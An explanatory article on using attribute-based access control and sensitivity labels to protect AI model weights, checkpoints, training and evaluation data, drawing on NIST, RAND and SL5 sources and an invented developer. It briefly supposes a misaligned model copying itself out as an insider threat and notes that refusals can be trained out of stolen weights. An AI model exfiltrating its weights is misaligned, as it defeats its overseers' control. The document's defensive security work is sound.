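# Attribute-Based Access Control with Sensitivity Labels for AI Model Weights and Training Data

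## Attribute-based access control and the files it protects at an AI developer

Attribute-based access control (ABAC) is a way of deciding who may read, copy or change a computer file. For each request, software checks facts about the person, the file and the circumstances against a written rule, then allows or refuses access. The US government promoted the idea as a way for agencies to share information. An AI developer can instead use it to keep outsiders, and most insiders, away from its models and data.

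Suppose a researcher at an AI company asks to download a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. (The weights are the numbers that a model learns, and they determine what it can do.) The decision should depend on whether she works on the project that produced the checkpoint, whether the company has vetted her for material this sensitive, how much harm a leak of this file could do, and the state of her laptop. It should also depend on what she asks to do, because downloading the file is much riskier than running the model on a company server, which the file never leaves. During a suspected break-in, the company may need to refuse a request it would normally approve. Many systems check the user's name, which doesn't establish any of these facts.

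According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, training a large model takes so many teams that many people end up with access to the weights. The paper's first line of defense is to give access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report researchers' view that an alleged recording attempt at OpenAI shows why AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

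### What the files contain and what they are worth

Most of the training checkpoint is data kept by the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights during training. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the sizes for a model with 166.7 billion parameters, at four bytes per number. The weights take about 621 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte) and each set of averages takes another 621, for a total of roughly 1,863 GiB. Everything else in the checkpoint takes 0.04 GiB. A thief who only wants to run the model can drop the averages and store the weights at two bytes each, which leaves about 310 GiB, a sixth of the original.

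The averages, or optimizer state, are mainly useful for resuming training. *LLMTailor* (2026) reports that resuming without them can cause large spikes or noisy updates. But the optimizer file it describes also contains a full-precision copy of the weights, so if a developer puts a strict rule on the model file and a looser one on the optimizer file, anyone who can read the optimizer file can still get the weights.

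The finished weights are the obvious target for theft. The research organization RAND (2024) singled them out because they embody the data, algorithmic improvements and computing power that went into making them, with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These are old figures for old models, but the gap between the two costs is enormous. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that stolen weights could also come without any of the safeguards that surround a commercial model.

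Intermediate checkpoints differ in their value to a thief. One from early in a training run is too weak to be worth stealing for its abilities. One from the end of pretraining may be nearly as capable as the final product, and some thieves may prefer it because the developer has often not yet trained it to refuse harmful requests. According to the Google DeepMind paper, attackers are likely to go first for the weights after post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into a usable one, but the paper recommends protecting every stage. Access to weights can also reveal some of the innovations behind them, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

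Fine-tuning adapters are small sets of extra weights that specialize an existing model for a task. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) counts such updates among a model's parameters, along with the weights themselves. An adapter is useless without its base model, but if the base model is public, the adapter may be the only secret. RAND notes that the size of frontier models makes copying them easier to notice, which gives them some protection that small adapters lack. A saboteur can also change a model's behavior by swapping one adapter for another, without touching the base weights.

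Choosing a sensitivity label for training data is harder. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from aggregators, so a rival could gather similar raw data without theft. The filtered version is more revealing because it shows what the developer chose to keep, but losing the raw version may be more dangerous because it still contains what the filters were meant to remove. Filters are also imperfect. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) cites a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national ID and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

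Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel call the dataset the most critical and sensitive asset of any AI system, whereas RAND chose the weights. They probably disagree less than it seems, because RAND confined its study to theft and copying, while the Intel researchers also consider sabotage. In their scheme, someone who can make arbitrary changes to the training set gains influence over every model trained on it, even without access to those models. So a dataset of public web pages can still need strict limits on who may edit it, even though there is little reason to keep it secret.

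Evaluation sets, the questions and tasks on which a developer tests its models, attract attackers who want to read them and attackers who want to alter them. The results show where a model fails, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues regard those failures as a guide for later attacks. Someone who alters the tests or the results could get a flawed model approved or influence the settings for the next training run. If a training job reads the evaluation questions by accident, later scores mean very little, so the developer may also want to block some of its own programs from reading them.

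Attackers can tamper with a file in storage as well as in transit, and *Sentry* (2025) accounts for both insiders and outsiders who plant backdoored models or poisoned datasets. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (2026) explains that Safetensors, a file format from the company Hugging Face, rules out hidden code because it permits only arrays of numbers and a short header. The older Pickle format has no such restriction, so a doctored checkpoint could run a program on the machine that loads it.

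Other inventories are longer. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds training pipelines and reward models, which score a model's answers during training. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds research, software and the model's outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that algorithmic know-how also exists in conversations and people's memories, which file permissions cannot protect.

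The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. The case for guarding the files therefore rests mostly on how bad a theft would be and on the suspicion that a competent thief would keep it secret.

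### Lists, roles and clearances

The simplest arrangement is an access control list, which records who may use a file and what each person may do with it. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) point out in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* that the file's owner makes this decision before anyone requests access. The entry then stays until someone tells the owner that circumstances have changed, and if nobody does, people accumulate privileges. At an AI company, for example, a researcher who moved to another team a year ago might still be able to open her old team's checkpoints.

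In role-based access control, an administrator defines roles, such as "pretraining engineer", and attaches permissions to each. A new engineer who is given the role gets its permissions. This allows central management and saves much of the work of maintaining access lists, but it works poorly when a decision depends on several facts. Hu and colleagues give the example of medical records that only staff in certain places with recent privacy training may open. An administrator can create a role for each such combination, but the number of roles grows very quickly.

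Under mandatory access control, a central authority rather than the file's owner decides who may access a file. The authority gives each file a classification and each person a clearance, and the system refuses anyone whose clearance is too low. Under discretionary access control, the owner may choose who has access. Both approaches became established in US Defense Department systems in the 1960s and 1970s, and the use of sensitivity labels on model weights derives from the mandatory approach. In its basic form, mandatory access control compares only a label with a clearance, so it doesn't check other factors, such as whether the person's laptop has its security patches.

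### NIST's definition of ABAC

NIST published the guide by Hu and colleagues as Special Publication 800-162 in January 2014 and last updated it in August 2019. It defines ABAC as a method that grants or denies requests by testing attributes and conditions against policies written in the same terms. As a formula:

decision = policy(subject attributes, object attributes, operation, environment conditions)

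The subject is the person, program or device that makes the request. In the opening example it is the researcher, but at an AI developer it may well be an AI agent. Thiergart and colleagues already count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat. The object is the protected resource, here the checkpoint. An attribute is a name with a value, such as "clearance = 3". The operation is what the subject wants to do, such as read, copy or delete. It matters a great deal for model files because theft requires read access and sabotage requires write access. Environment conditions are facts about the moment rather than about the subject or object, such as the time or the current threat level. The only substantive change in the 2019 update was to a diagram, which now shows these conditions as an input to the decision. The policy is the set of rules that determines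 whether to allow the request. One software component can make that decision and another can enforce it.

The guide exists because federal policy recommended ABAC before there was an agreed definition of it. In November 2009 the Federal Chief Information Officers Council published a plan that told agencies to start evaluating attributes when controlling access. The second version, published in December 2011, recommended ABAC as a model for sharing information between dissimilar organizations. Agencies then had to buy ABAC products, but it was unclear what to buy. In its abstract for the draft guide, NIST complained that vendors had spent a decade adding ABAC-like features to their products without general agreement on what those features should be, so buyers could not judge the benefits. Route Fifty, a news site for state and local government, traced ABAC to XACML, a 2003 standard language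 for writing access rules, and warned that deployment would not be easy.

OASIS's *Draft response to NIST 800-162*, from the committee that maintains XACML, asked NIST to delete a sentence about the lack of a common understanding and to say instead that many XACML products existed and all shared the same basic functionality. Products that follow one standard do share basic functionality, but NIST was describing a market in which many products followed no standard. The final guide's introduction to ABAC omits the disputed sentence and presents XACML as one framework consistent with the model.

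Hu and colleagues also describe access lists and roles as "in some ways special cases" of ABAC. A list is a policy that tests one attribute, identity, and a role-based system is a policy that tests another, role. This seems right as a statement about what each system can express, but the systems differ in when the decision happens. Hu and colleagues note that an owner who adds a name to a list has already weighed that person's identity, the file and the context. The list just preserves the result, whereas ABAC evaluates these factors again at every request. A developer could imitate ABAC with enough lists or roles, but Hu and colleagues warn that proving compliance would be difficult and costly, and that a changed requirement might mean hunting for every place that needs an update. ABAC can enforce either mandatory or discretionary control.

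According to the guide, one of ABAC's main benefits is that it can accommodate users the file's owner has never heard of. For example, a hospital rule might let all nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. A newly hired nurse who is given the right attributes can start work without anyone editing a rule or a record. This is useful for agencies that want to share. For a company guarding its weights, it also carries a risk, since anyone who acquires the right attributes, honestly or otherwise, gets in without the owner hearing about it. The same property does help with files. A training run keeps producing new checkpoints, and each can come under the existing rules as soon as it has its attributes, so nobody has to write a new access list for it.

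None of this shows that ABAC is worth the money, because the guide disclaims any analysis of alternatives and does not compare ABAC's cost and effectiveness with those of other models. It also assumes that the subject's identity is genuine and leaves authentication to other documents, so a thief with a stolen login is outside its scope, as are many of the attack vectors against weights that RAND lists. ABAC can work without identifying the requester, but Hu and colleagues caution that accountability may suffer unless the system ties each request to a user, and a company investigating a missing checkpoint would want that record.

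### An invented developer

AI companies publish little about their internal permissions, so this section uses an invented company, called the example developer. It has three projects, Alder, Birch and Elm, and each checkpoint, dataset and evaluation set belongs to one of them. Each file also has a sensitivity level from 1 (lowest) to 4, based on how much harm could result from disclosing or altering it. Each staff member has a clearance from 1 to 4, which is the highest level the company has vetted them for.

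Suppose the researcher from the opening, who works on Elm and has clearance 3, requests a level 3 Elm checkpoint. With an access list, she gets it only if somebody remembered to add her. With clearances alone, she gets it, but she can also get every level 3 file from Alder and Birch. An attribute rule can require both the clearance and the project, along with a managed laptop and no active security alert. If she transfers to Birch next month, the rule will block her next request for an Elm checkpoint, provided someone has updated her project attribute.

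## Sensitivity labels for checkpoints, weights and training data

An access rule can compare a researcher's clearance with a checkpoint's sensitivity level only if someone has assigned the checkpoint a level. Governments have long labeled documents, but model files are harder to label. Nobody can judge how sensitive a file of weights is by reading it, and developers constantly make new files from old ones, so each new file needs its own label.

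### Levels, compartments and dominance

A sensitivity label usually combines a level on an ordered scale with a set of unordered compartments, or need-to-know groups. Oracle's *Solaris Trusted Extensions Label Administration*, a manual for an operating system that enforces labels, gives a sample scale whose numbered levels rise from Public through Internal Use Only and Need to Know to Registered.

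The example developer uses its projects as compartments, so a label looks like (3, {Elm}). Most files belong to one project, but a file built from two projects' work belongs to both, and a file that the whole company may use belongs to none.

Label A dominates label B if both of these conditions hold:

level(A) ≥ level(B)

compartments(A) ⊇ compartments(B)

The second condition means that A's compartments include all of B's. A person may read a file only if her label, made up of her clearance and her projects, dominates the file's label.

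The researcher who works on Elm with clearance 3 has the label (3, {Elm}). If she requests an Elm dataset labeled (2, {Elm}), her label dominates the dataset's because her level is high enough and her project matches. If she requests an evaluation set that the Elm and Birch teams built together, labeled (2, {Birch, Elm}), her level is still high enough, but the comparison fails because she doesn't work on Birch. It would fail even if her clearance were raised to 4.

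The evaluation set's label doesn't dominate hers either, because its level is too low. Some pairs of labels therefore can't be ranked. But any two labels have a lowest label that dominates both. It has the higher of their two levels and all the compartments of either, which here gives (3, {Birch, Elm}). *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls the operation that finds this label the join. The join is the obvious way to label a file made from two others.

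### Choosing a level for a checkpoint

Very few published schemes specify which sensitivity level a checkpoint should get. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, a project page last updated in January 2026, proposes matching existing security controls to the model files that NIST considers critical, but doesn't assign levels to those files. RAND's five security levels for weights grade a company's defenses by how strong an attacker they can resist, but don't grade the files themselves.

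US government secrecy rules have the same gap. ISOO (2026), the office that oversees classified information across federal agencies, prohibits staff from entering such information into AI systems that are on the internet or otherwise lack accreditation for it. Its notice has no rule for labeling weights trained on classified information. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan for such training in accredited data centers, which would embed information from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models.

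A developer therefore has to write its own criteria. ANSSI's *Sensitive Data and Processing* (2025), a guide from the French cybersecurity agency, recommends starting with one scale of impact for the whole organization. Its sample scheme rates the effects of a compromise as minor (level 1), significant (level 2), serious (level 3) or critical (level 4). A single scale is useful for model files because a leaked checkpoint might cause very different harms, such as costing the company revenue or helping someone build a weapon, and its level has to reflect both. The simplest approach is to score the checkpoint for each kind of harm and use the highest score.

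Measured dangerous capabilities should probably count most in choosing a label, since they bear directly on what a thief could do with the file. But a training run may save a checkpoint every few hours, while thorough tests for hacking or biological skills can take much longer. Until the tests are finished, the developer needs a provisional label based on what it expects the run to produce, and should err on the high side. A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because better prompting or some extra training might bring out an ability the testers missed.

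Training stage is an easy substitute for these tests, because the training software can record it when saving the file. It works well for very early checkpoints, which can do little. It is less informative about later ones, whose abilities depend on the model's size and training data.

A base checkpoint, saved at the end of pretraining, has not yet learned to refuse requests, which is the main reason to give it a higher label than the released model. But a thief who has the released model's weights can train the refusals away, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. So if the worry is theft, refusals justify only a small difference between the two labels. They matter more if the worry is an employee who can run the model on company servers but cannot copy or retrain it, since she has to get past them. A developer may also keep a version trained to comply with every request,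 for use in safety tests. That version belongs at the top of the scale because it has the finished model's usefulness without its refusals.

The base checkpoint can also deserve the higher label if the company publishes the released model's weights but keeps the base checkpoint private.

A model's sensitivity label should be at least as high as that of its training data, because models can memorize some of that data. The University of Toronto's *Digital Asset Classification Standard* requires every system to meet the standard for the most sensitive data it handles, and a developer could apply the same rule to a model.

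Commercial value raises a new flagship model's sensitivity level, but that value falls as competitors catch up, while the risk from dangerous capabilities does not decline in the same way. Storing the reason for a level alongside the level itself helps a reviewer two years later judge whether the reason still applies.

### Separate labels for secrecy and integrity

If each file had only one label, the developer would have to give its scraped web pages a high level to prevent tampering, and everyone who needed to read those public pages would then need a high clearance. The Commonwealth of Virginia's *Data Classification Standard* (2025), which applies to state agencies, avoids this problem by giving confidentiality, integrity and availability separate sensitivity labels. The availability label covers data that an agency must be able to restore within eight hours, or with no more than four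 hours of lost work. The latest checkpoint of an expensive training run might qualify, along with its optimizer state.

The example developer uses two scales, one for the harm from disclosure and one for the harm from alteration. Some of its Elm files have these levels:

| File | Secrecy | Integrity | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from early in pretraining | 2 | 3 | Weak, but the rest of the run builds on it |
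| Checkpoint from the end of pretraining | 4 | 4 | Strong and without refusals; every product starts from it |
| Test version that complies with every request | 4 | 2 | Strong and without refusals; no product uses it |
| Weights of the released model | 3 | 4 | Refuses harmful requests; customers depend on it |
| Scraped public web pages | 1 | 3 | Anyone can collect them; edits could reach later models |
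| Filtered web pages, ready for training | 2 | 4 | Shows the developer's choices; goes straight into training |

The word "integrity" also has a second meaning. Virginia's integrity label marks data that the agency must protect from unauthorized changes. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, an integrity label can instead list everyone who might have written the data. Combining two sources combines their lists of writers, so mixing a trusted source with an untrusted one produces untrusted data. The scraped web pages have very low integrity in this second sense because strangers wrote them, but they still need protection from further tampering once the developer has checked them. A company that wants to track both facts needs two attributes.

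### Labels for datasets

Under Virginia's standard, agencies first identify the type of data, such as health records or payment card details, and then decide how sensitive it is. Keeping these steps separate helps staff notice datasets that are harmless alone but sensitive together. This separation also suits training data, because many restrictions on a dataset have little to do with how much harm a leak would cause.

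A company may have to delete a person's records on request, or may have permission to use them for only one purpose, and a level from 1 to 4 cannot express either condition. The developer needs an additional attribute that marks the dataset as personal data, and needs to define it carefully. In Virginia's scheme, the label "Personal" is for employees' own files that happen to be on state computers, and agencies may use it only when disclosure would not affect the state's risk. Social security numbers have a different label, "Personally Identifiable Information", so a strict rule for everything marked "Personal" would cover the employees' own files but not the social security numbers.

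Virginia also has a special category for AI training data. Before an agency uses a dataset for training, it must document a policy that makes the data eligible. The data's owner must approve the use in writing and acknowledge that removing the data from the trained system may be impossible. This approval is separate from permission to read the data. An analyst may be allowed to read a file of customer complaints that no training job may use, so the dataset needs an attribute for approved uses as well as a sensitivity level.

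Licensed data often has a low secrecy level, since a publisher may sell the same newspaper archive to several AI companies. The contract can still limit which models may train on the data and for how long. It is better to record these terms as separate attributes, such as an expiry date, than to raise the secrecy level. A higher level would restrict access more than the data's secrecy requires, and it would not stop people with access from using the data after the license expires.

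Hazardous data does belong on the scale of levels. The most detailed published scheme comes from Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. They sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from it:

- BDL-0 is for the vast majority of biological data, and has no restrictions.
- BDL-1 is for data that would teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.
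- BDL-2 is for properties such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals.
- BDL-3 is for properties such as transmissibility and virulence, in families likely to infect humans.
- BDL-4 is for variants that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics.

There is some evidence that such data matters. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left viruses that infect complex organisms out of its training data, and the model did poorly at predicting the fitness of human viruses. Some of the researchers behind the BDL scheme then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting unseen viral sequences and which SARS-CoV-2 variants escape immunity. Someone with the excluded data could therefore undo part of the effect of leaving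 it out, which is a good reason to control the dataset as well as the model.

It is less clear whether the levels are in the right order. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, so they put plain sequences at BDL-1. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the scheme would need revision if models can learn enough from them. They call their examples of data types preliminary.

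The scheme also connects data labels to weights, so that a model in effect inherits the restrictions on its training data. Researchers would use the most hazardous data inside secure computing environments, bringing their code there instead of taking the data away. If someone trains a model there on high-hazard data, the environment should block the export of the raw weights.

### Labels for derived files

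A developer can apply the same idea to every new file. When a job finishes, it records its output in the company's catalog with a list of the files it used, and software derives the output's label from the labels on those files. This works only if the list is complete. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with other US and allied agencies, advises organizations to track the training data behind each line of models and to store each lasting change to a piece of data as a new entry.

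The usual rule is to give a file the highest label of its inputs, or more exactly their join. The NSA recommends a version of this rule, in which the output of an AI system generally has the same classification as the input data. How well the rule works depends on the kind of file.

A quantized copy stores the same weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. It should keep the original's label because it usually has nearly all of the original's abilities and is easier to steal. The optimizer state should also have the same label as the weights, since its file may contain a full copy of them.

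A fine-tuned model, meaning one trained further on new data, should start with the join of the original model's label and the new data's label. This label can be too low because it doesn't account for the purpose of the training. Suppose someone trains a public model on a public set of questions and answers so that it stops refusing requests. Both inputs are at level 1, so their join is too, even though the new model is more dangerous than either input.

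The rule can be too strict for adapters. If an engineer trains an adapter for a level 4 model on harmless public data, the rule puts the adapter at level 4, even though it is useless without the model. But the level of the training data is a reasonable guide to the adapter's level when she uses secret data to train one for a public model.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. If one comes from Alder and the other from Birch, the merged model belongs to both compartments, and only people on both projects may use it. *Flowsh* (2026) shows the same effect with lists of readers. If A, B and C may read one file and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read anything derived from both, and one more merge could easily leave no one with access.

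Distilled models are the hardest to label. Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a large one, the teacher. If the teacher is at level 4, the rule puts the student at level 4 too. But distillation is often used to produce a small, cheap model for wide release, and the student may or may not have kept the abilities that put the teacher at level 4. The rule can't distinguish these cases because it is based only on where a file came from, not on what the model can do.

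Applied strictly, the rule eventually moves almost everything to the top level. A join is never lower than any of its inputs, so each new file is labeled at least as high as its most sensitive source. Suppose that 2% of a company's original files are at level 4, and that each new file draws on ten of them at random. About 18% of the first generation of new files will be at level 4. If each file in the next generation draws on ten of those, the share rises to about 87%, and one generation later it is practically 100%. Real files share many of their sources, so the increase would be slower, but nothing in the rule reverses it. In AI development, a single level 4 document in the training data puts the base model at level 4, then the synthetic text that the model generates, and then the next model trained on that text.

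Once every file is at level 4, the level no longer distinguishes more sensitive files from less sensitive ones. The company has to give nearly everyone clearance 4 or stop work, and it will probably give out the clearance. The Tasmanian Government's *Protecting official information* tells agencies to choose the lowest reasonable classification. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a related problem at the Pentagon, where a memo blames outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction".

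The rule can also set labels too low. If a company spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model entirely on public web pages, all the inputs are at level 1, so the weights are labeled level 1 too. That is far too low, because the value and the danger come from the training itself. The same thing happens on a smaller scale when someone collects harmless documents in one place. DoD's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2026 Information Security*, a training guide for US defense staff, warns that unclassified information can become classified when aggregated.

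The join therefore works best as a provisional label. The example developer registers each new file with the join of its inputs' labels, then applies its criteria for checkpoints. These criteria can raise the label immediately, but lowering it requires a separate decision.

Another approach is to keep sensitive data from spreading through the whole model. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (2023) divides the training data into security domains and requires that data from domains a user may not access have no influence on the answers the user gets or on the probability of each answer. A developer could then keep the level 4 material in a separate part of the model and give the rest a lower label. This would help protect secrets in the training data, but it would not help if the model is dangerous because of what it learned from ordinary data.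 The developer also has to plan this separation before training starts.

### Lowering a label

Inherited labels only rise, so somebody needs the power to lower them. If an engineer lowers a label by mistake, people may copy the file before anyone notices, and restoring the label will not recover the copies. Raising a label by mistake is much less harmful because it only delays her colleagues until someone corrects it.

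The example developer lets any employee raise a label provisionally. To lower a level, the team that owns the file applies to the security team, where someone who does not need the file makes the decision. To remove a compartment, the lead of that project also has to agree. If a model merges Alder and Birch models, for example, Alder's lead cannot approve the removal of the Birch compartment. The company records each decision, as Virginia requires its agencies to do when they change the classification of confidential data.

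The evidence needed to give a derived model a lower level depends on why the original file had its level. If the reason was a dangerous capability, the team should test the derived model itself and try to restore the capability through further training. If a distilled student still doesn't show the capability after a serious effort to restore it, there is a good case for a lower level.

If the reason for the label was sensitive training data, the best evidence would be a comparison with a model trained without that data. Bloomfield and colleagues call for systematic experiments of this kind. Such experiments are expensive for large models, so a developer may instead try to extract the data from the finished model. Failing to extract it is reassuring but not conclusive, because someone else may have a better method.

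If a file's secrecy level was set for commercial reasons, the passage of time may be enough to justify lowering it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "shelf life" for how long a technique stays valuable, which depends on whether better techniques replace it and how soon competitors discover it independently. A developer could set a review date for each file based on its expected shelf life. If the developer publishes a model's weights, it can lower their secrecy level to 1 the same day, but the integrity level of its own copy stays the same.

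The case for access to data can change even when the hazard does not. Bloomfield and colleagues would remove the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because sharing it quickly can greatly benefit public health. A company using ABAC could keep the label unchanged and include the outbreak as an environment condition in its access rule. The restrictions would then return when the outbreak ended, without anyone having to restore the labels.

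Changing a file's label can also affect the files derived from it. *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* (2023) treats declassification as one kind of label update and assumes for simplicity that updates spread instantly. In a real company, updates take time to spread. If someone discovers hazardous records in a level 2 dataset, the security team has to find every model, adapter and synthetic dataset that came from it, which is another reason to keep a complete list of inputs.

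Often the best solution is to leave the original label in place and write a less revealing version of the file.

### RAND's report on algorithmic insights

The fullest published account of how sensitivity labels could work inside an AI company is the July 2026 RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. It covers algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better) and excludes weights and raw datasets. Its labels are therefore for code and documents, and applying them to checkpoints goes beyond what the report covers. Checkpoints are in one way easier to protect than insights, because a company can keep them on a few servers.

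In May 2025, the researchers held a workshop in San Francisco with twenty experts in security and AI, ten of whom attended in person. They also conducted follow-up interviews and a targeted literature search. The experts judged which attacks were feasible for which attackers and how well defenses would work. The researchers then calculated "gap scores", which compare the attackers' perceived abilities with the perceived strength of the defenses, and used them to adjust their recommendations. They listed 44 attack vectors, six of them new since RAND's earlier work on weights, and defined five insight security levels. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000. Level 5 is aimed at the most important operations of the most capable states, with perhaps 1,000 people and $1 billion. These results are informed opinion, and nobody has tested whether a company at level 3 loses fewer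 secrets than one at level 2.

Formal labels and ABAC first appear at level 3, which is meant to stop organized criminals and malicious insiders. The company adopts a classification policy with names such as "internal", "restricted" and "highly restricted", based on competitive harm and security risk. Labels on sensitive files give the compartment, sensitivity and handling rules, and the operating system can use them to block actions such as copying to an unapproved cloud service.

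Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central principle for protecting insights, and illustrate it with an invented company where one team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power. Dr. Chen, on another team, needs to know how the recipe depends on the training data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 1, the company's systems are more secure, but any employee can still open the recipe. At level 2, teams by custom share only what others need, so Dr. Chen gets a summary through her manager.

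At level 3, the compartments become formal and have code names: ALPINE for the recipe and SUMMIT for Dr. Chen's team. The owner of ALPINE authorizes a transfer, and a researcher with ALPINE access writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The summary is tagged with its origin and classification, and the monitoring system raises an alert because nothing has passed between these compartments before. The recipe keeps its original label, and a thief who broke into all of SUMMIT's systems would find only the summary of it.

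At level 4, two people in ALPINE must approve the transfer, and each compartment has its own encryption keys. The operating system also tags any document that Dr. Chen writes using the summary and applies the same export restrictions to it. This label inheritance could cause the same upward drift if nobody is responsible for clearing tags that are no longer needed. At level 5, the two teams work in separate buildings, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works in ALPINE, and she receives the summary on a removable drive while two people supervise.

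The report warns that these measures slow research. The burden is small at levels 1 and 2 and noticeable at level 3, while levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organization works. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which compartments prevent. The experts agreed that compartments were necessary, and those who stressed security did not generally deny the disruption, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it for a particular company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave developers to decide that and to choose which insights to protect. A company could reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thought attackers were mainly after the weights.

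## Attributes of people, automated jobs, devices and circumstances

A label on a checkpoint is useful only if the company also has accurate facts about whoever requests the file. Some of these facts rarely change, such as a researcher's citizenship. Others can change between two requests, such as whether her laptop has the latest patches. The facts come from different parts of the company, so no single team can confirm all of them.

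### Project membership

Companies use project membership to approximate need-to-know, the principle that people should see only what their work requires. At the example developer, each project's lead decides who belongs to it, since the lead knows who is doing the work. Human resources would be a poor substitute, because its records follow reporting lines and people often work on projects outside their team. But human resources should be able to end all of someone's memberships when they leave the company.

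Each membership has a start date and an end date:

project = Elm; start = March 2; end = August 31

The start date lets a lead register a new colleague in advance. The end date is more important, because it keeps people from accumulating old memberships. If the lead forgets to renew a membership that is still needed, the researcher loses access and complains, so the company hears about the mistake the same day. Very short memberships don't help much, since a lead who has to renew forty people every month will probably approve them all without checking.

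Someone who works on both Birch and Elm has both values, which she needs to open the evaluation set that the two teams built together. She could also move information between the projects, for example by pasting a Birch training recipe into a document labeled only Elm. Operating systems that enforce labels have long reduced this risk by letting people work with less than their full rights. If she chooses Elm when she logs in, neither she nor any program she runs can open Birch files until she switches. This prevents accidental copying and limits what malware can reach, but she could still retype the recipe from memory.

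Engineers who maintain the storage system may need any project's files when something breaks. If the company adds them to every project, their accounts become the most useful ones for an attacker to steal. It's better to give an engineer a project membership that lasts a few hours and is tied to the repair she is working on.

Membership doesn't show which of a project's files someone needs. If Elm has 200 people, many of them may never need its weights. Smaller compartments would help, but they would add to the friction that RAND's experts worried about. A member of Elm who wants to steal its weights would also pass the membership check.

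### Clearance

The security team should set a researcher's clearance, since her manager wants her to start work as soon as possible.

The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues includes a clearance scheme for AI companies that want to withstand the most capable states. It has five "sensitivity levels", SenL-1 to SenL-5. The name suggests labels for files, but the standard assigns them to jobs. A company gives every position a level based on its access to critical infrastructure and to "covered models", the ones that need the strongest protection. Whoever fills the position then goes through the matching checks and accepts the matching obligations:

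| Level | Vetting | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary corporate access) | Baseline checks and a disclosure form | Standard nondisclosure agreement; acknowledges monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Adds reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and her references | Adds notice of travel and acceptance of two-person approval |
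| SenL-5 (custodians of weights) | Same kinds of interviews as SenL-4 | Adds special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal checks and account audits at the two lowest levels to intensive monitoring of how SenL-5 staff use compartmented systems. The interval between screenings shortens from 18 months at SenL-1 to 13 months at SenL-5. The company also rescreens anyone who moves to a job with a higher level, or whose monitoring raises a concern.

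These intervals are short by government standards. Cloudaware's *PS-3 Personnel Screening (L)(M)(H)* reproduces the rules of FedRAMP, the US program for approving cloud services, which call for a reinvestigation in the fifth year for a top secret clearance and the tenth for a secret one. But checking more often only partly makes up for checking less thoroughly, because a company must rely on sources it can lawfully access, and these won't include an intelligence agency's files on foreign recruiters.

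Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether any private vetting is sufficient at this level and how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard. A revised draft of the screening rule, the SL5 Task Force's *PS-3 Personnel Screening*, offers a formal partnership with government as an alternative to the five levels. According to the draft, the partnership should give the strongest assurance but might require new legal authority.

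State law is another obstacle to vetting. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes a California statute that applies when an employer hires an outside firm to prepare an investigative report on someone. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the person's written permission and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these requirements can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates shouldn't see counterintelligence assessments of themselves.

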